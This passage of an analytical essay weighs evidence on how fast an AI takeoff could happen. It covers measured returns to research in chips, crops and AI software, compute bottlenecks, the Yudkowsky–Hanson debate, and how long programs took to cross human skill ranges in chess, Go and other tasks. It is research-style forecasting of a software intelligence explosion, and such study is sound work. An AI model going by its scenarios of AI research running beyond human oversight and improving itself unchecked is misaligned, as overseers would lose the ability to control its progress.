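| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 3 million-fold | 5.2 | 1.14 times | 0.57 times |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.2 to 0.3 | 8 to 40 times | 4 to 20 times |
| Whole-economy productivity, since the 1930s | 20-fold | 2.6-fold | 0.32 | 9 times | 4 times |

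Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers also doubled each time, each doubling of density would take a little over half as long as the last. Each doubling of the economy's productivity, by contrast, takes about nine times as much research as the one before. Even if the number of researchers doubled each time, each doubling of productivity would take about four and a half times as long as the last.

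The two values lie on opposite sides of 1 mostly because they measure different kinds of thing. Research effort grew by similar amounts in both cases. But chip density is a count of parts, which can rise a millionfold without making anyone a million times better off. Productivity measures the value of what people produce from given inputs, so it can be far harder to double than density. It therefore doesn't follow from an r of 5.2 that ideas about chips are plentiful in an absolute sense, or from an r of 0.32 that AI could never improve itself.

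A feedback loop also depends on how much additional research each gain in the technology provides. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers speed up by the same factor as their chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case by representing AI research as a set of links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates without outside help if that product plus the direct effect of existing technology on further discovery exceeds 1. In Jones's notation, the direct effect is 1 − β, so the loop through AI has to be stronger than β.

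For chips, β is about 0.19 if λ is 1, which is a low threshold. To meet it, ten years of progress, or five doublings, would need to make chip engineers about twice as productive. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years ahead would speed Intel up by about 6%. On that guess, engineers who merely use computers fall far short of the threshold, while engineers who run on them far exceed it. For the economy as a whole, the threshold is about 3.1, which even a one-for-one loop would not meet.

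A weaker form of Yudkowsky's challenge still holds. For chips, he was right that rising difficulty alone would not prevent acceleration. If difficulty rose steeply enough to stop software engineers from accelerating, human progress in chips would have been no faster than the growth of the workforce, and density would have risen at most about 18-fold. Instead, it rose 3 million-fold. Yudkowsky saw part of this in 2013, when he noted that the power of Intel's processors doubled faster than the company's spending on research and factories.

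However, growth can accelerate without producing a hard takeoff. With the chip figures, a feedback exponent of 1.81 and a starting rate of 35% a year, the growth equation gives a thousandfold rise in about 3.6 years, compared with 20 years at the old pace. The first tenfold gain takes three years, the next less than six months and the last less than a month. So even the record most favourable to an explosion puts the rise within the human-timescale window, although its final stages would be too quick to follow. By the same equation, engineers who started out a hundred times faster than humans, with equally fast factories, would complete the rise in about two weeks, but the record of human engineers doesn't show whether this would happen.

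Adding researchers also speeds up progress less than making existing ones faster by the same factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that a hundred times as much research effort over one year would produce progress at only about thirty times the usual pace, since people working at the same time get in one another's way. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. If the chip engineers become more numerous instead of faster, applying this λ lengthens the time for the thousandfold rise to about 4.8 years, but it does not change whether the returns are above or below 1.

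The same work estimates from the whole-economy record what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Ten times the present effort would not be enough, because problems get harder along the way. At the historical rate, keeping progress steady for another century would require about 28 times as many researchers by the end. Making that progress ten times as fast would require 280 times today's number in the final year, and more if they duplicated one another's work. A human workforce could not grow that much, but software might, provided that it had the chips to run on and that research was held back by a shortage of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that research also involves experiments and tinkering, so adding thinking alone becomes less and less useful.

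### Doubts about the measurements

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title, arguing that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so the post argues that needing 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling is unsurprising. Measured by the transistors each researcher adds, productivity has risen enormously. The objection to the title is fair, but it doesn't affect r, which compares one proportional growth rate with another, whatever kind of growth we call normal.

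The blog Nintil objects to the choice of companies. The semiconductor result depends heavily on whether the sample includes Intel, and research productivity falls much faster when it does. Perhaps Intel became worse at research while ideas stayed just as easy to find. But the figure Bloom and colleagues chose lies near the middle of their alternatives, and research effort would have to have grown 3 million-fold to bring r for chips down to the threshold of 1. No plausible choice of firms gives growth close to that.

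The figures for the whole economy are easier to dispute. An essay in Asterisk argues that Bloom and colleagues mistake weak markets for a shortage of ideas. If seed companies breed better varieties but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. The essay relies on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues that measures research output by patents instead of productivity. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of a rise. There is no sign of the steep fall you would expect if ideas were running out. Firms also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar, those whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. But the stock market has come to value the average patent less, and less productive firms have gained market share from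 more productive ones.

If this is right, 0.32 underestimates the returns to research itself, because it also reflects the failure to put ideas to use. An AI improving its own code would not have to persuade customers to adopt its ideas, as seed companies have to persuade farmers. But patents are a doubtful measure too. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. The number of patents per dollar can also stay constant while research gets harder, if each patent adds a smaller proportion to what already exists. This dispute doesn't affect chip density, which can be measured whether or not anyone buys the chips.

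A more basic problem is that nobody knows exactly which research to count. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a much lower r. Useful ideas also come from neighbouring fields, and some of the progress credited to researchers may come from better equipment. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but could not work out how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They could include only technologies that they could match with the relevant research, and these may not be typical.

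Productivity growth is the economic growth left after economists account for labour and capital, so it depends on how they account for them. In one model, part of this remainder comes from resources moving to better uses, so less of it is attributed to ideas, and r is lower.

Erdil and colleagues report that often none of the available measures of research effort predicts progress better, to a statistically significant degree, than a model in which effort has no effect. A useful measure should at least pass that test. One can always calculate a ratio between two series that rise smoothly for decades, whether or not one causes the other. For chips, causation may even run the other way. Yudkowsky mentions that Intel may have set its research budget to keep to the schedule that the industry expected from Moore's law. The smooth exponential would then be partly the result of planning, and the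 underlying difficulty might have risen unevenly.

Falling productivity per researcher may also have a cause that would not apply to AI. Yudkowsky suspects that social factors reduce the average scientist's contribution about as fast as new scientists arrive. A large group of researchers may include many who are less able or who spend their time competing for grants. Copies of one good AI researcher would not become less able as their number grew, although they might well all have the same idea.

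Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that established industries need ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. They add that the same seems to hold for software and AI algorithms unless AI itself contributes to the research, so the returns to AI research are the figure to look for.

### Measured trends or underlying causes

The argument about chips was also about how to predict anything unprecedented. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued undisturbed past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He wanted to know why minds like that would still need eighteen months to double the speed of their chips. Kurzweil answered that such minds were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought it was backwards to treat the trend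 as the basic fact and assume the engineers would be whatever it required.

Hanson was more careful. In a 2008 post he wrote that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that we should test them on familiar cases before relying on them for distant ones. He favoured what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the "outside view" in 1993, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by picturing the shops they will visit, and picturing more detail makes their estimates worse. For AI, Hanson used the earlier jumps in economic growth as the similar cases. By Hanson's standard, Yudkowsky's "difficulty curve" was suspect because nobody had measured one.

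Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for this year's shopping because it is much like last year's. It should work much less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. One sign is that everyone picks different past cases for comparison. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could settle this disagreement, whereas people who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence about them.

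His alternative was the Lucas critique, an argument about inflation and unemployment. The curve linking the two was based on years when the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve moved. On this view, Moore's law is like the curve because it depends on who does the engineering, while an account of how difficulty, knowledge and effort combine might still hold if the engineers changed.

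This is a convincing criticism of plain extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if its next chip still took eighteen months. But a millionfold cut in that time would also be surprising unless the factory ran a million times faster too. The trend would therefore very probably steepen, but the example doesn't show by how much.

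Economists have since at least partly met Hanson's demand for concepts tested on nearby cases, by measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find in chips, crops and medicines. Their parameters provide the kind of underlying account that Yudkowsky asked for, based on the kind of ordinary data that Hanson trusted. But the parameters range from about 0.2 to 5, depending on the technology, and Yudkowsky's own rule gives no reason to use the chip figure for AI rather than the crop figure.

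These parameters might also change during an AI takeoff. The value of λ comes from human researchers, who differ in talent, learn slowly and get tired of coordinating with one another. Nobody has measured it for copied software. The value of β comes from technology that people have already developed, and further progress could be harder or easier. For example, the number of transistors kept rising under Moore's law after about 2004, but the speed at which a processor carries out one instruction after another stopped keeping pace. Cunningham and colleagues also allow the elasticities in their model to change, so AI progress could accelerate on its own for a while and then run into a shortage of labour, data or computing power.

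The Lucas critique therefore weakens any claim that the old curves rule out a soft takeoff, just as it weakens Kurzweil's claim that the old pace will continue. Yudkowsky's reading of the chip record implies that the new pace should at least beat a doubling every eighteen months, since faster engineers should outpace slower ones. Ruling out a soft takeoff would require a much higher minimum, a pace fast enough to take AI through the human level in less than a year.

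## Measured returns to research on AI software

Since the returns to research, r, vary widely between technologies, a forecast for AI needs an estimate for AI itself. Most recent estimates are for AI software, meaning everything that improves an AI system apart from computing power: the model's design, its training method, its data, and the tools around the finished model. An AI that took over this research could keep improving itself without waiting for new chips. Eth and Davidson call this process a software intelligence explosion if it accelerates.

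### Measuring progress and effort

Researchers usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency. They choose a fixed result, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and track how much computing power, or compute, systems need to reach it. Efficiency doubles each time that amount halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model to the same level by a factor of 700, so efficiency had doubled about every nine months. To measure research effort, researchers count the people who publish papers in the field or the staff of leading AI companies.

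Fitting Jones's equation, with efficiency as A and effort as L, then gives an estimate of r, or λ/β. The data come from human researchers, but the same parameters give a forecast for AI researchers. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the feedback exponent p is again 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

Eth and Davidson calculate that, if λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 37% less time than the one before when r is 3, and 35% more when r is 0.7.

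This reasoning is imprecise because most efficiency figures measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the two kinds of efficiency improved at almost the same pace, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Tadepalli reports roughly similar rates for language models too, although the figure for running them comes from a few models over a short period.

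### Five kinds of software

Most later work starts from the estimates that Erdil and colleagues made for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into compute savings, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform. From 255 observations, they estimated an r of 0.83. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by that of testing, 23%, would have given 2.4. This shortcut can mislead when λ is small, and for Stockfish λ was only 0.39.

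For each of the other four kinds of software, only one overall rate of improvement was available. Each estimate of r started from a very wide range of possible values, about 0.03 to 38, which was then narrowed using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | about 12% |
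| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 | a little over 50% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 | 75% to 95% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 75% to 95% |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | over 95% |

The range and the chance for chess assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Computer vision is probably the best guide to modern AI, because it relies on the same kind of neural networks as language models. Linear programming and SAT solvers usually don't use neural networks, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in data rather than compute.

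The vision estimate relies on a single finding, that efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The 95% interval for that doubling time is 4 to 25 months. Dividing growth rates gives an r of about 3.3 if the doubling time is 4 months and about 0.5 if it is 25 months.

Eth and Davidson begin with these figures but argue that r for AI as a whole should be higher, because the figures leave out improvements made after the main training and new abilities that don't show up as savings of compute. Each of these might double r, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden modelled the process in more detail, including the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and how far software is from its limits. Tadepalli gives their central value for r as 1.2 and their range as 0.4 to 3.6, based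 on computer vision.

These estimates agree partly because they share data. In a forum version of the paper, also titled *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden write that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the survey, and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, also takes its value of about 1.25 from the survey and allows roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. Four publications with central values near or above 1 are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be.

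### Estimates from language models

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that r is about 1 for recent language models, because efficiency, research staff and the supply of AI chips have each tripled every year. They also list other published rates of algorithmic progress: 1.5-fold a year for small models, 2.5-fold for the largest ones, and tenfold when the estimate covers every kind of software improvement. If research inputs triple each year, these rates imply an r of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 respectively.

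The newest estimate of r is Tadepalli's 1.07, published in October 2026. It is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories growing about 2.4-fold. In 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, r is above 1. The choice of inputs again matters a great deal. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put r above 4. Counting the compute used for experiments as part of research effort would lower r to 0.8. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and most of the efficiency figures cover the decade or so before.

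Tadepalli also gives an estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central value is 1.89, and their whole range, 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1. So researchers who study the same technology disagree about whether break-even is plausible.

An explosion in Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. The return for this, estimated from the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It is above 1 in 85% of simulations, and both returns are above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this last figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out AI with better judgement about research directions than any human, which may make an explosion look less likely than it is.

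### What these returns imply for the length of a takeoff

The length of a takeoff depends on both r and its initial speed. The table shows the range of r for which a thousandfold rise takes between one and thirty years, calculated using Eth and Davidson's rule for successive doublings. The last column gives the share of Tadepalli's distribution for efficiency returns that falls within that range, assuming the distribution is roughly lognormal.

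| First doubling after AI takes over | Values of r that put the rise in the window | Share of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 0.66 to 3.0 | 86% |
| 1 month | 0.55 to 0.95 | 33% |
| 3 days | 0.45 to 0.63 | 9% |

With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, most of the estimates give a soft takeoff, including many with accelerating returns. Eth and Davidson use one month as their main example because they expect AI researchers to far outnumber today's human ones. With a one-month start, about 60% of the distribution gives a rise that takes less than a year. In their extreme case of three days, even an r of 0.9, at which progress keeps slowing, would produce ten doublings in about six weeks.

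High returns alone can't produce a hard takeoff in this model. As long as λ is no more than 1, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before, because ideas still get harder to find. So ten doublings take at least about twice as long as the first, whatever r is. If the first doubling happens at the recent pace, all ten take at least nine months. For all ten to take only a few weeks, AI would have to complete the first within a week or two of taking over the research.

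Yudkowsky's claim requires returns clearly away from break-even. The estimates cluster near break-even, with error ranges wide enough to include both a process that soon slows down and one that keeps accelerating, so they don't exclude a soft takeoff. They don't establish one either, because with a fast enough start most of the same values of r would carry AI through the window in months or weeks.

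### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research also uses large amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. The estimates of r come from years when compute grew along with the number of researchers. If AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

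How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. If the two start out equally important and labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, the standard formula for combining two inputs gives a rise in research output of about 35-fold when σ is 2.58. Output rises less than threefold when σ is 0.61, and not at all when σ is zero.

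Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ in two ways from the records of four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results. When they treated all research compute as the input, they found that labour and compute were strong substitutes, with σ at 2.58. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, their estimate was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

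The conflict comes from different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be informative. Firms had far more compute in 2024 than in 2014, but an experiment on a near-frontier model also needed far more. If small experiments are just as informative as large ones, firms could run many more useful experiments in 2024. If only near-frontier experiments count, much of the extra compute went into making each one larger. The data are not enough to determine which assumption is right, and Whitfill and Wu add that they had to construct their compute and wage series from limited information.

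The feedback loop doesn't work if research needs people and frontier-scale experiments in fixed proportions and the number of such experiments stays constant, because extra AI researchers then contribute nothing. L drops out of Jones's equation, and p falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β, which is always below 1. With the values for Stockfish and a starting rate of 1 per year, a thousandfold rise would take 54 years instead of nine.

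Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Plentiful AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving the tools around a finished model.

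These are good reasons to doubt that σ is exactly zero for every kind of AI research. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge an important limit to the first reply. If the frontier advances as fast as the compute needed for a given experiment falls, useful experiments will still take a lot of compute, because researchers may learn little about a model many generations later from tests on one the size of GPT-3. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. The new range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is centred on 1 in proportional terms. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming hardware is fixed and no one steps in to prevent it.

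Training time is a separate obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the previous one, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number fits into eight months. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. However, developers can't use the same gain to make the next system more capable.

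The supply of compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI could improve no faster than that, a thousandfold improvement would take nearly six years. A severe compute bottleneck would therefore tend to make a takeoff soft, provided people kept building chips.

### Gains that depend on scale

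An algorithm's benefit may also depend on the amount of compute used. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year. If only those gains continued when compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1 and progress would slow sharply.

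Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual calculation is wrong to treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute at every scale. They illustrate the problem with an extreme law in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until developers obtain more compute.

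They offer another explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more compute each year. They would have had little reason to look for methods suited to machines that nobody could build yet. If so, the record partly reflects what people chose to work on, and researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find more improvements that work at that scale. This is plausible, but nobody has seen how AI research would go if compute stopped growing for a long time.

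More recent price data suggest the opposite. Another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Tadepalli also uses, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year among models whose weights anyone can download. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, this implies an r of nearly 1.4. The study measures the cost of running models rather than training them, and the largest models may have helped improve the smaller ones. Even so, its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost all progress disappears when performance is held fixed.

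Returns could also change during the takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts that add to its total cost, where AI can improve only one part. If the parts cost the same at first, making the improvable part almost free only doubles overall efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue against an early limit, pointing out that a human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. There seems to be room for at least a hundredfold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do.

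### Feedback from chips and the wider economy

A software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might still accelerate with help from other industries. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of sectors in which better technology in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. They derive a condition for accelerating growth. In the form Cunningham and colleagues give, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a table of feedback strengths is above 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops.

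Suppose, for example, that a 10% improvement in AI software raises the pace of software improvement by 8% and the pace of chip improvement by 3%, while a 10% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip improvement by 8% and the pace of software improvement by 3%. Growth in either sector alone wouldn't accelerate, because the sector's pace of improvement would rise by less than its level. But if both improve by 10%, the pace in each rises by 11%, and growth accelerates. An r slightly below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

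In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Several years of accelerating growth could easily count as a soft takeoff, though how long AI would spend near the human level depends on the shape of the curve. Feedback loops through the economy are slower than those within software because they require earning money and building factories, so an explosion that needs them is less likely to be over in weeks.

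### Data that would narrow the estimates

The most useful missing figure is the rate at which frontier AI systems become more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress leads to an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024. Measuring each improvement at several model sizes would also show how much of the progress depends on scale.

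Better data on research effort would also help. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public figures for the last category.

A company could test whether labour can replace compute by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan such randomised trials, but running them inside a leading laboratory would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, AI researchers would soon run short of compute.

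## How long machines have taken to pass through the human range

The dates on which programs reached successive levels of human skill show how fast AI has improved, whereas estimates of the returns to research forecast how fast it should improve. For a given task, we can count the years between when a program first matched a beginner or an ordinary adult and when one first beat the best human. If AI usually passed through this human range in weeks, that would be good evidence against a soft takeoff. If it usually took years or decades, that would be considerable evidence against the claim that history rules out a soft takeoff.

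### Crossing times for single tasks

AI Impacts has worked out these dates for several tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a computer strategy game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

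Chess has the best records. Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest any human has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800, apparently without giving a source, and ends 49 years later, in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. Many people would choose 1997 as the end date, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year. That would still give forty years, though a weaker player can win a single match.

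The choice of starting point makes more difference. Programs gained an average of 43 points a year over the 49 years. At that pace, they would have taken 33 years to reach the human maximum from the level of an average player, about 1500, and 16 years from professional level, about 2200. Programs improved at about the same rate after passing that maximum. The best program gained another 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or 47 a year.

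The dates for the other games are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) begins with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It ends with Chinook, which never beat the champion Marion Tinsley but drew six games against him in 1994 before he withdrew with cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early Go programs, because they didn't play in tournaments. The StarCraft figure is for an incomplete crossing. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, and that how it compares with humans depends on how quickly it is allowed to issue commands.

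Programs took only three years to pass through the human range at labelling photographs, largely because the lower and upper marks are close together. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the lower mark at 81% correct, the median score of five people who had five guesses per picture. The upper mark is 94.9%, scored by a researcher who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody labels these photographs competitively, so a talented specialist might do better. Programs had already spent at least fourteen years below the lower mark.

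Machines can also take a long time to close a small gap in performance. Programs that detect diabetic eye disease started just below the level of individual experts and took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

These are only a few tasks, and most are games. Still, none of the crossings took less than three years, and most took decades.

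### AlphaGo

Go is also the best-known example of a fast crossing. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. DeepMind announced the result the following January, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. During that match Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that AIs had once been about as good as the best human players, "and it was a week in late January". He considered human-level skill a small and unremarkable part of the range of possible skill. DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence if AlphaGo had been exactly as strong as Lee on that day.

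AlphaGo then played some strange moves and lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that this partly invalidated his post. He thought that programs might spend longer than he had expected being superhuman in some ways while still having flaws that humans can find and exploit.

The thirty years is the time from beginner to champion, whereas the week is the time the leading program spent level with the champions. A program that keeps improving will be level with any particular player only briefly, and how briefly depends on how fast it improves and how close counts as level. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, put the strongest October version of AlphaGo well above 3000 Elo points and Lee at about 3500. If AlphaGo gained 400 to 600 points in the five months between the matches, it spent seven to eleven weeks within 100 points of Lee's rating (a player 100 points behind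 wins about 36% of games). A week is therefore probably an underestimate, but on this measure parity did last only months.

Much of AlphaGo's lead came from resources that no one had previously put into Go. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. A version of AlphaGo with a single graphics processor was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its rival program. Brundage noted that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He thought this might mean that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range, and that the same project ten or twenty years later might have gone directly from amateur to superhuman.

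In September 2021 Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who like Christiano forecasts AI progress, discussed this record in online messages. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of playing strength, which DeepMind equated with 230 Elo points. By 2012 the best programs were strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, roughly in line with the old trend, and within one or two stones of the best humans.

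Christiano thought the next step did break the trend. By 2017 DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the stone as a unit after the fact because it made the curve look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph dated from before AlphaGo.

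Go programs reached champion level roughly on trend, but their improvement beyond that level did not follow the trend. Go is therefore not a simple example of either kind of takeoff. It also suggests that machines can pass quickly through the top of the human range when a well-funded team enters a field that others have neglected.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of technology to find out how unusual such leaps are. It measured each leap by how many years early the progress arrived, compared with the previous trend. Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so they arrived 95 years early.

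AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a hundred years or more. Many of these jumps depended on how one drew an unclear earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke from the earlier trend, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. The researchers chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

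*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten events, which include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years. The first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful per unit of weight as the best conventional explosives, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

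Some of the jumps came from steady progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes got gradually faster from 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped by centuries' worth of progress. Grace notes that someone watching both trends could have predicted a similar jump for missiles. AI could follow the same pattern, because a system that can do most of the steps of a research project completes no projects alone until it can do the remaining steps.

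The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the data on earlier warships better.

AI has produced fewer jumps on this measure than its reputation suggests. Between 1984 and 2018, computer chess ratings never jumped by more than ten years' progress at once. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the ImageNet contest, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. Many people date the current era of AI from that result, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does not count it as a ten-year jump. However, only two earlier contests were available for comparison,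 too few to establish much of a trend.

Measuring a jump by the years of ordinary progress it covers makes jumps in fast-moving fields look small. If AI software doubles in efficiency every nine months, a thousandfold gain equals seven and a half years of ordinary progress. A hard takeoff could produce that gain in a week and still fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The rarity of century-long jumps is therefore weak evidence against a hard takeoff. The jumps that did happen are also weak evidence for one, since most were in fields where ten years brought little progress.

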